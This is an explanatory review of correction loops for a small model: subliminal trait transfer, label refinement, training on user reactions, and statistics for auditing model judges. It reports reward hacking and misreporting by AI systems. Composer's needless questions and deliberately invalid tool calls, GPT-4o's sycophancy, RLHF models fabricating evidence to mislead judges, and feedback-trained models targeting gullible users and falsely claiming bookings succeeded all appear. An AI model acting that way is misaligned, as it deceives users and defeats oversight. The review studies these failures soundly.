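van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love a certain animal, such as owls, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. A filter removes anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of these sequences and ask it to name its favourite animal. A control student trains on numbers from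 a teacher with no such instruction. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning, and with a general tendency to misbehave.

The replication found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. The largest effects involved politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. A simple classifier could barely distinguish one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so checking the data before training probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

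The effect depends on several conditions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between unrelated models. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect also depends on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computation. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also mostly required the same standing instructions in training and testing. In one set-up, where the teacher model favoured wolves, the student mentioned them in 50.4% of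 its answers under the instructions used in training, but in 12.9% with no instructions. The rate before training was 8.9%.

A student model may pick up a teacher's preferences from a correction loop even if it never sees the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge that was told or trained to prefer a certain animal scored each list. The student trained only on its own lists and those scores. Its preferences shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal pair and method. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers mostly stayed the same. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They also report that judges that preferred rude, harsh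 or persuasive writing influenced the students' answers in some cases.

Reverse KL may not help here, even though it slowed the planted list error. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared how fine-tuning and two forms of distillation pass on misbehaviour through harmless-looking data. According to Li and colleagues, on-policy distillation with reverse KL passed it on more strongly than fine-tuning did. They suggest that a general trait can spread through choices the student already makes often, whereas their planted error depended on one rare choice.

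For the shop, the risk is probably greatest if the teacher and the small model start from the same weights, for example if both are versions of one open model. A teacher from another family would reduce that risk, and it would probably share fewer of the small model's mistakes.

### Better uses for unreliable corrections

Whoever corrects the small model will sometimes be wrong, so it matters how training uses the corrections. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) compared two ways of using judgments about which of two answers is better. One was the preference training of Rafailov and colleagues, which adjusts the model directly. The other uses the judgments to improve the training answers and then trains a fresh model on them.

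To imitate a weak supervisor, they had small models write the original training answers and judge between pairs of answers. The models under supervision were larger, with up to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, works like this:

1. Split the training answers into two halves and train a model on each half.
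2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it didn't see, so that it can't just repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Have the supervisor compare each new answer with the old one, and replace the old answer if the new one seems better. At most 15% of the answers change in a round.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the updated answers.

Models trained on the weak supervisor's answers were more accurate than the supervisor. Preference training then added little or nothing, and sometimes made them worse, while label refinement improved them modestly in all four combinations of task and models. In the smallest mathematics test, both methods' scores stayed between roughly 35% and 39% through all the rounds.

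When preference training could change the model freely, the model learned the supervisor's errors of judgment. A large β in the loss kept the model close to its starting point, but then it couldn't unlearn the mistakes it had picked up from the original answers. With perfect judgments, preference training worked well. Label refinement can make large changes without building on a flawed model, because it starts afresh each time.

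The supervisor's judgments still matter. When the researchers replaced answers without asking the supervisor, accuracy fell. They write that the training answers improve as long as the supervisor chooses the better one more than half the time, but this holds only if the new answers are about as good as the old ones. Suppose the new answer is right and the old one wrong on a share u of the questions, the reverse is true on a share v, and the supervisor picks the right answer with probability s. If every preferred answer goes into the training set,

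change in the accuracy of the training answers = us − v(1 − s)

With u = v = 10% and s = 60%, accuracy rises by 2 points. If the old answers are better, with u = 5% and v = 15%, the same supervisor lowers accuracy by 3 points. To raise it, the supervisor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. The shop could use this method to clean up its archive of rewritten replies, but it should first check on a sample that the small model's new replies are about as good as the old ones.

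Ye and colleagues also tried the method with people. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and up to a minute to compare each pair. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", described a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced this with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Label refinement again did better than preference training over two rounds. But the results most resembled those from the simulations with poor answers and accurate judgments, so the workers were probably good at comparing answers even in a hurry. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who can't tell which answer is better.

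## What goes wrong when users' reactions serve as the corrections?

The shop can get corrections most easily from its customers, who already react to the small model's replies by clicking a thumbs-down, asking the same question again, or saying thanks and leaving. To train on these reactions, the engineers turn each one into a reward, such as +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Reinforcement learning then makes replies with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

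This loses most of what a correction normally contains. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each reply changes the weights in proportion to

(r − b) × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here r is the reply's reward, b is the average reward, and ∇ log p is the direction in which the weights must move to make token yₜ more likely. Every token in the reply shares the same r − b. If a customer gives a thumbs-down to a reply with the right refund amount and the wrong date, training makes both less likely. Over thousands of replies, right amounts also appear in well-liked ones, so the model gradually learns to avoid what the disliked replies have in common, which may be wrong dates but may also be bad news.

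Most users don't react. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that people put a heart on only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI chatbot. So they trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave predicted hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts than a version trained without that reward, or about 28 more per 100,000 messages, but its average helpfulness score was 16% lower.

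The model had learned, among other things, to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye turn after turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. With a third of the weight on hearts, the model got 9.7% more of them, its helpfulness fell by 4%, and the repeated goodbyes didn't appear.

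### A new version every five hours

Whether a programmer keeps or deletes a suggested edit is more informative than a heart reaction. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model Composer on what users do.

Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version of its model and converts their responses into rewards. Cursor updates the model's weights, runs the new version on its own tests, including one called CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version Cursor is updating. The rewards are noisy, so each update uses billions of tokens of interactions.

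Cursor compared versions in A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much these gains matter.

The share of edits that users keep can also rise while the model becomes less useful. Suppose Composer makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 72, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 8. Users keep 80% overall. If Composer stops making half of the risky edits, users keep 76 of 90, or 84%, but they get four fewer edits they wanted.

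Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose a kept edit scores +1, a deleted one −1, and a question 0. If the user will keep the edit with probability q, making it scores 2q − 1 on average, so asking a question scores higher whenever q is below 50%. Cursor changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits after its monitoring showed the rate falling steeply. The team couldn't penalise every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

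The other evasion involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid a bad reward by issuing an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now keeps these examples and counts them as negative. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

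OpenAI had several checks in place when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail why those checks failed.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also did well on offline tests, which use stored questions, and in an A/B test with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off and were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the model.

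The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, when some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

These events are well established, since OpenAI was describing its own decisions, but the cause is less certain. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer, more cautious account gave an "early assessment" that the changes may together have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI reported no comparison with a version trained without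 that data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from it.

Changes that are harmless separately could add up to a problem. Suppose a flattering reply loses 0.20 on the main reward signal. If the thumbs signal alone adds 0.15, or some other change alone adds 0.10, flattery still has a net loss. With both changes, it gains 0.05 overall, and training starts to encourage it.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would take testers' impressions more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix, because eliminating sycophancy would probably require larger changes in how companies train models.

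### Approval can rise while accuracy doesn't

Flattery is at least visible to a careful reader. A model can also earn approval by making its wrong answers harder to recognise. If a is the share of answers that are right, h the share of right answers that people approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve, then

approval = a × h + (1 − a) × f

Training on approval can raise any of the three, but only a rise in a means that more answers are right.

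Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. For question-answering, one reward came from people's judgments of similar answers, and another from general preferences between chatbot replies. Then 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

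| | Passages, reward from similar answers | Passages, reward from chat preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after training | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |
| All judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The middle row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Accuracy barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points in the case where approval rose by 9.4. With the first reward, people were wrong about which of two answers was right 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

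The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own. One faulty program passed every test a student had written but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its error was easier to find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. The reward is therefore a more likely cause of the misleading answers than the training method.

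The experiment made it easy for the models to earn rewards for wrong answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for anyone to read properly in three minutes. Programs earned their reward automatically by passing the two easiest official tests, because the students in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often a current model misleads people. But the shop's customers also have little time to check a reply, and often can't check it.

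### Learning which users are easy to please

A model trained on users' reactions can infer something about the person who will react, which a model trained on paid raters' judgments usually can't do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would use this information by training Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful replies.

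In one setting, users told the model about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to encourage those users and give the others sensible advice. The users' descriptions showed which group each user belonged to, for instance by implying that someone was gullible, but the result also held when the clues were less obvious.

A hypothetical example shows why training favours this. Suppose 2% of users are easily pleased, and 90% of them approve of encouragement but only 30% approve of sound advice. Among ordinary users, 10% approve of encouragement and 80% approve of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice then gets 79.0% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. Giving each group what it likes gets 80.2%, and a company would see only a small, welcome improvement in its average.

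In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't work well either, even when they made up 75% of the data. In the setting about temptations, these examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests without making it less harmful.

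Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this training. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward harm. The experiments show that models can learn to find such users if they exist, but don't measure how many real users are like that.

Neither experiment seems to have been repeated directly on current models. The nearest recent test is Kongsilp's, which also included a simulated online shop where the user knew whether a purchase was right. A small model practised there every day and trained every night on the attempts that a second model judged successful from the user's reactions. The second model sometimes mistook polite thanks for approval. In three of five runs, one to three such mistakes on the first night cut the small model's score to between 0 and 3 out of 100, and it never recovered. With the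 true outcomes as feedback, its score reached 62.

A better reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier reader, and four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. The test was somewhat generous, because Kongsilp had included a nearly identical polite give-up among the examples in the new reader's labelling guide. By day 60, those four runs' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 for unknown reasons, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. The model was copying its own failures because users had been nice about them, which isn't evidence of manipulation.

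### What users know that a model judge doesn't

Reactions can also contain information that no model judge has. A programmer may delete an edit because it breaks an unwritten convention, and a customer knows what they meant by an unclear question. This is probably part of why models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study repaired more answers when they were given the user's complaint.

Reactions can also predict later behaviour. Han and colleagues found that a 10-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted heart score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. But Meta hadn't trained those versions directly on hearts, and a predictor that is accurate for ordinary replies can fail once a model learns to write replies that score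 well on it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such a failure in Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model for users' conversations, whereas successful versions had typically won 50% to 65%. It won only 43.7% according to another reward model, for conversations with Meta's staff and testers. When real users tried it, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta has since tried to keep these win rates below 65%.

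Meta also decided not to train these chatbots directly on predictions of whether a user would click thumbs-up. Users tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and click it after the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also clicked it at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was exchanging pleasantries. Meta now uses the predictions only as one of several scores for choosing which replies to train on. Training directly on them would have given these chatbots too little reward for clarifying questions, the same behaviour that helped Composer avoid bad rewards. A behaviour can therefore be overused or underused depending on how a company counts reactions.

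Live users can expose cheating that a benchmark would reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, but people with work to do are less forgiving. Cursor reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, engaged in unexpected reward hacking on artificial tasks where it had to rebuild a deleted feature and automatic tests checked the result. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and try tricks there to get a better reward.

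But Composer's two evasions in live use don't support the argument very well. Making broken tool calls worked because Cursor discarded those examples, along with any complaints about them. Cursor discovered the other evasion, asking clarifying questions, by monitoring the edit rate, not through users' displeasure. Users are most likely to expose cheating when they can see it and Cursor counts those examples.

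### What checked each loop

An independent check on these loops has to use something other than the reactions that the model trains on. OpenAI's A/B test didn't qualify, because it measured whether users liked GPT-4o, and the new reward signal had already trained the model to be liked. All four loops did have other checks:

| Loop | Checks besides the users' reactions | What they caught |
|---|---|---|
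| Cursor's Composer | CursorBench and other tests, monitoring of the edit rate | Monitoring revealed the needless questions |
| GPT-4o | Offline tests, expert testers | Some testers had doubts, but OpenAI released the model |
| Meta's chatbot, trained on hearts | Helpfulness and safety scores, researchers reading replies | Helpfulness scores fell, and the researchers noticed the goodbyes |
| Meta's social chatbots | A second reward model, tests of general ability | The two reward models disagreed about version 12 |

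Some of these checks were less independent than they look. Han and colleagues used the same helpfulness model to train the chatbot and to score it, so the chatbot could also have learned to get high scores from that model without being more helpful. CursorBench doesn't rely on users' reactions, but good results on its tasks don't show that Composer will still attempt a difficult edit for a real user.

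None of the companies reported how many of the answers in live use were right, and a friendly chat may have no right answer. The shop can check some of its answers, because its payment records show whether a customer who said thanks ever got the refund. Kongsilp suggests learning from such later events, including returned items and repeated requests, since people don't return a purchase or ask again out of politeness. But these events come late, and a loop that updates every five hours would usually have retrained the model before the customer found out whether the answer was right.

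## How can one tell whether a correction loop is accurate enough?

The easiest figure to collect is how often the larger model agrees with the small one or with a second checker. This doesn't measure accuracy, because models that make the same mistake also agree. Agreement with human labels is better evidence, but it can be high even when the larger model is useless as a judge.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can agree with the truth at any rate from 50% to just under 100% even when its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. Suppose a small model gets 90% of its replies right, and a judge passes 90% of all replies at random without reading any. Then 81% of all replies are right and passed, and 1% are wrong and flagged, so the judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time. Its pass rate also matches the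 model's accuracy. If the model were right 99% of the time, a judge that passed 99% at random would agree with the truth 98% of the time.

They also show that a judge agreeing with the truth 95% of the time can put a model's accuracy up to five points too high or too low, and that the error can differ from model to model. Without further assumptions, such a judge can reliably rank two models only if their true accuracies differ by more than ten points. Successive versions of the shop's model will usually differ by much less.

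High agreement between a judge and people may even make a false finding more likely. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems scored by biased judges. On rating scales, the raw scores produced false differences most often when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers commonly call "almost perfect". On right-or-wrong verdicts, higher agreement lowered the risk, but at an agreement of 0.81 the false-positive rate could still be about 37%, compared with the intended 5%. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error but a steady preference, such as for longer replies, agrees with people on most items, while its preference creates a clear difference between the two systems' scores.

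Some "human" labels may also come from a model, so their source is worth checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model, because people scored only 15 of the 54 test items and a model calibrated against those people labelled the other 39.

### Audits that use ground truth

To find out whether corrections help, the shop can log each reply before and after correction and mark both versions by the same rule, such as whether the amount and date match the payment record. It can then calculate the correction and corruption rates from the log. Reitich points out that both marks must measure the same thing. If the first mark records whether the reply was right and the second records whether the corrector approved it, the shop can count catches and false alarms but can't tell whether the final replies were better. The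 shop should also log the instructions and information given to the corrector, since changing either can change the rates.

Payment records and software tests can check every answer they apply to, not just a sample. But an audit finds only the errors its rule covers. A payment record won't show that a reply left out the return deadline, just as OpenAI's release tests didn't detect GPT-4o's flattery.

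Planting errors lets the shop measure the catch rate without first having to search for errors. It could change one detail in each of 100 correct replies, mix them into the review queue, and remove them before customers see them. The result depends heavily on which errors it plants. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs containing planted wrong figures. When allowed to check between one and nine lines, it corrected 89% of the figures copied from another company, but only 44–67% of each of the other kinds, such as figures with swapped digits. A figure copied from another company appeared twice in the same brief, which probably made it easier to spot. A test made up mostly of such errors would overstate the reviewer's catch rate.

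Measuring the catch rate on natural errors requires a second review of a random sample that includes replies the corrector didn't flag, because those contain the errors it missed. Suppose the corrector passes 900 of the week's 1,000 replies and flags 100. A second reviewer checks all the flagged replies and finds that 60 are wrong. The shop now knows that 40 flags were false alarms, but it still doesn't know the catch rate. The reviewer then checks 100 of the passed replies, chosen at random, and finds six errors. That suggests about 54 missed errors among the 900, so the corrector caught roughly 60 of 114, or 53%.

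This estimate is still rough. With six errors in a sample of 100 passed replies, the true error rate among passed replies could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2% to 12.6%, which puts the catch rate between 35% and 75%. To narrow the range, the shop should spend most of its extra effort checking passed replies, even though most of them will be fine.

Unlike the parcel carrier's auditors, the second reviewer should judge each reply without seeing the first verdict or knowing which pile the reply came from. Second reviewers also miss errors. If this one finds only 80% of them and found six in the sample, the sample probably contained seven or eight.

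### Removing a judge's bias with a few human labels

Human labels are expensive and a model judge's verdicts are cheap but biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The judge marks a large number of replies, people label a small random sample that the judge also marks, and the difference between the two sets of marks on that sample corrects the judge's average:

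estimated accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ jᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ (hₖ − jₖ)

Here j is 1 if the judge passes a reply and 0 if the judge flags it, and h is 1 if a person finds the reply right and 0 if not. The first sum covers the N replies that only the judge has marked, and the second covers the n replies that people have also labelled.

Suppose the judge passes 9,000 of 10,000 replies, or 90%. People label another 200 replies from the same week:

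| | Reply is right | Reply is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 160 | 16 | 176 |
| Judge flags it | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

In this sample, the judge passes 88% of the replies but only 82% are right, so its pass rate overstates accuracy by six points. The corrected estimate is 0.90 + (0.82 − 0.88), or 84%. This is higher than the 82% from the labels alone because the judge flagged more replies in the sample than in the rest of the week, which suggests the sample was slightly worse than average.

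Adding the judge's verdicts to the labels also makes the estimate more precise, reducing the 95% margin of error from about 5.3 points to about 4.3. More verdicts would hardly reduce it further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from using 200 replies to estimate the judge's bias.

If the judge is poor, adding its verdicts in this way can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight the less closely they track the human labels. When N is much larger than n, this version is worth about

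n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.39, so the 200 labels do the work of about 330.

Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2, and preferably 0.4 or more. People should label at least 30 randomly chosen items for each system or condition in the comparison. These labels must be separate from any used to improve the judge's instructions, because a judge tuned on certain replies will seem less biased on them than it is elsewhere. The method works with 30 labels, but the result is imprecise. If the example had used 30 labels instead of 200, its margin of error would be about 11 points.

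### Why the judge can at most halve the labelling

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at marking answers than the model is at giving them, no unbiased method that uses only the judge's verdicts and a random sample of human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This holds even with unlimited verdicts.

A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find raises at least one false alarm for every wrong answer it catches. Suppose the model gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and the judge makes 10 mistakes in marking all 100. If the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, its mistakes must all be false alarms, so only half of its 20 flags are right. If it misses five, its other five mistakes are false alarms, and again only half of its flags are right.

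For any judge that does better than chance, ρ² can't be larger than the share of its flags that are right. Here that share is at most one half, so the gain per label, 1/(1 − ρ²), is at most 2. The judge that catches every error comes close, with a ρ² of 0.44 and a gain of 1.8, while the judge that misses half the errors has a gain of only 1.25.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, the gain stayed below two in nearly every case, even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. The exceptions came when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are all old, but the proof doesn't depend on the models.

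The limit is looser for a shop that uses a large model to judge a small one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the small model, the largest possible gain is fourfold. Gains can also be larger when checking is much easier than answering, for instance when the judge can see the payment record. But the limit tightens as the small model improves, and it is strictest for the newest and most capable models, which have no more accurate model to judge them.

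### Passing uncertain cases upward with a guarantee

Even with an accurate average, the shop knows little about whether to trust the verdict on a particular reply. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which a judge decides only the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict, and a person can take over.

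The method uses a few hundred cases that people have already judged to set the minimum confidence a judge needs. Suppose the shop wants verdicts to disagree with people at most 10% of the time. The method starts with a very strict cut-off and gradually lowers it. At each level, it counts the disagreements among the cases above the cut-off and calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be.

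If a cut-off leaves 200 cases with 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6% and the true rate is below about 8.8% with 90% confidence, so the cut-off is acceptable. If a lower cut-off leaves 300 cases with 27 disagreements, the observed rate of 9% meets the target but the upper limit of 11.5% does not, so the search stops and keeps the last cut-off that passed. This procedure guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that the verdicts the system does give will meet the target.

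Jung and colleagues tested this on people's preferences between chatbot replies, using 500 judged cases to set the cut-offs. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, a chain of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave verdicts on 63.2% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those judgments. GPT-4 alone, with a cut-off based on the observed disagreement rate instead of the upper limit, met the target only 54% of the time.

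The judge's confidence was measured by showing it a few examples of earlier human preferences, repeating this with different sets of examples, and averaging the probabilities it gave to each answer. This worked better than asking the judge how sure it was. People also agreed less with each other on the cases where the system gave no verdict, so withholding one seems to have been reasonable.

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the 500. When the researchers set the cut-offs on replies from some chatbots and tested them on replies from others, the system still met the target more than 90% of the time, with slightly fewer verdicts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover new kinds of questions. The researchers also assume that disagreement generally becomes rarer as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out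 that this may not hold in practice and proposes training a separate confidence estimator. Sonnet's unanimous wrong answers about unsafe robot plans show how the assumption can fail.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee only covers agreement with the human majority, which may be wrong. It is also an average over all verdicts. If the shop's judge is right on 99% of delivery questions and 60% of customs questions, it could meet a 90% target overall while being unreliable on customs questions. The shop would need a separate cut-off for those, which requires more labels.

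### The error rate at which checking pays

None of these measurements determines how accurate is accurate enough, which depends on what errors cost. Lijo, an independent researcher, proposes a simple model that measures everything in minutes. A draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer who checks it for V minutes finds the error, if there is one, with probability 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and dealing with one that escapes takes c minutes. The expected total is

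V + q × [ (chance of finding it) × R + (chance of missing it) × c ]

The first minute of checking has roughly a q/k chance of finding an error, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q(c − R)/k is greater than 1, which means

q > k / (c − R)

If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with it when it is missed, the threshold is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. If the shop's model has a higher error rate than that, someone should check its replies. For a routine delivery question, an error might take 3 minutes to find, 4 to repair and 40 to deal with when it is missed. The threshold is then 3/(40 − 4), or about 8%, and a model with a 5% error rate would not need checking.

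Above the threshold, the best checking time is k ln(q/q₀), where q₀ is the threshold. In the first example:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

The last column shows that the final work doesn't get more accurate as the model improves from 20% errors to 2%, because the reviewer spends less time checking. A better model saves time, but it reduces escaped errors only once its own error rate falls below the threshold. Making errors easier to find, for example by showing the payment record beside the reply, lowers the threshold and so reduces escaped errors straight away.

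This model of an ideal reviewer assumes that a draft has at most one important error, that repairs always work, that the reviewer knows the true error rate, and that there are no false alarms. The last assumption matters most, because if a corrector spoils some right answers, the true threshold is higher than the formula suggests. The pattern in the last column also depends on how quickly the formula assumes long checks find errors. If they find errors more slowly or quickly than that, escaped errors will vary with the model's accuracy.

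Before it stops checking, the shop needs good evidence that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. If m random audits find no errors, it can be 95% confident of this once (1 − 0.0085)ᵐ falls to 0.05. That takes 352 audits, or roughly 3 divided by the threshold. If one audit finds an error, the total rises to about 560.

A model can be good enough and still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of 352 clean audits is 17%. The test also works only if the audits catch every error. If they catch 80% of errors, 352 clean audits show only that the true error rate is below about 1.1%.

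### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

The model predicts that a reviewer who trusts the drafts too much will work faster and let more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs on three companies' quarterly results. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it let through as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

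Lijo put a wrong figure in 12 of 40 drafts, an error rate of 30%. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer checked the drafts thoroughly and no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft and checked nothing in 29 of the 40. Nine of the 12 wrong figures got through, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

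The reviewer didn't get worse at recognising errors. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Skipping the check was also reasonable given the bad information it had been told, because a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of 18 minutes, less than the 27 minutes a full check would take.

Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafts' track record as unverified barely helped. Errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs, and in 26 of the 40 reviews the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. If the shop tells its checker how accurate the small model is, it needs to keep that figure up to date. Leaving it out may be safer, since in another part of the study a reviewer given no information about the drafter checked every line.

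That other part also shows the opposite mistake, which is checking work that doesn't need it. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs with no natural errors, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At a threshold of 4.5%, the briefs didn't need checking, and having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

The experiment is small and tests one reviewer model on one kind of task, with planted errors and with costs written into the reviewer's instructions. All the models are Claude models, and Lijo used Claude to help design, run and write up the study. The difference between 9 and 0 errors in the same 12 drafts is large enough to take seriously, but other reviewers, including people, may respond differently to a wrong error rate.

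### When the questions or the model change

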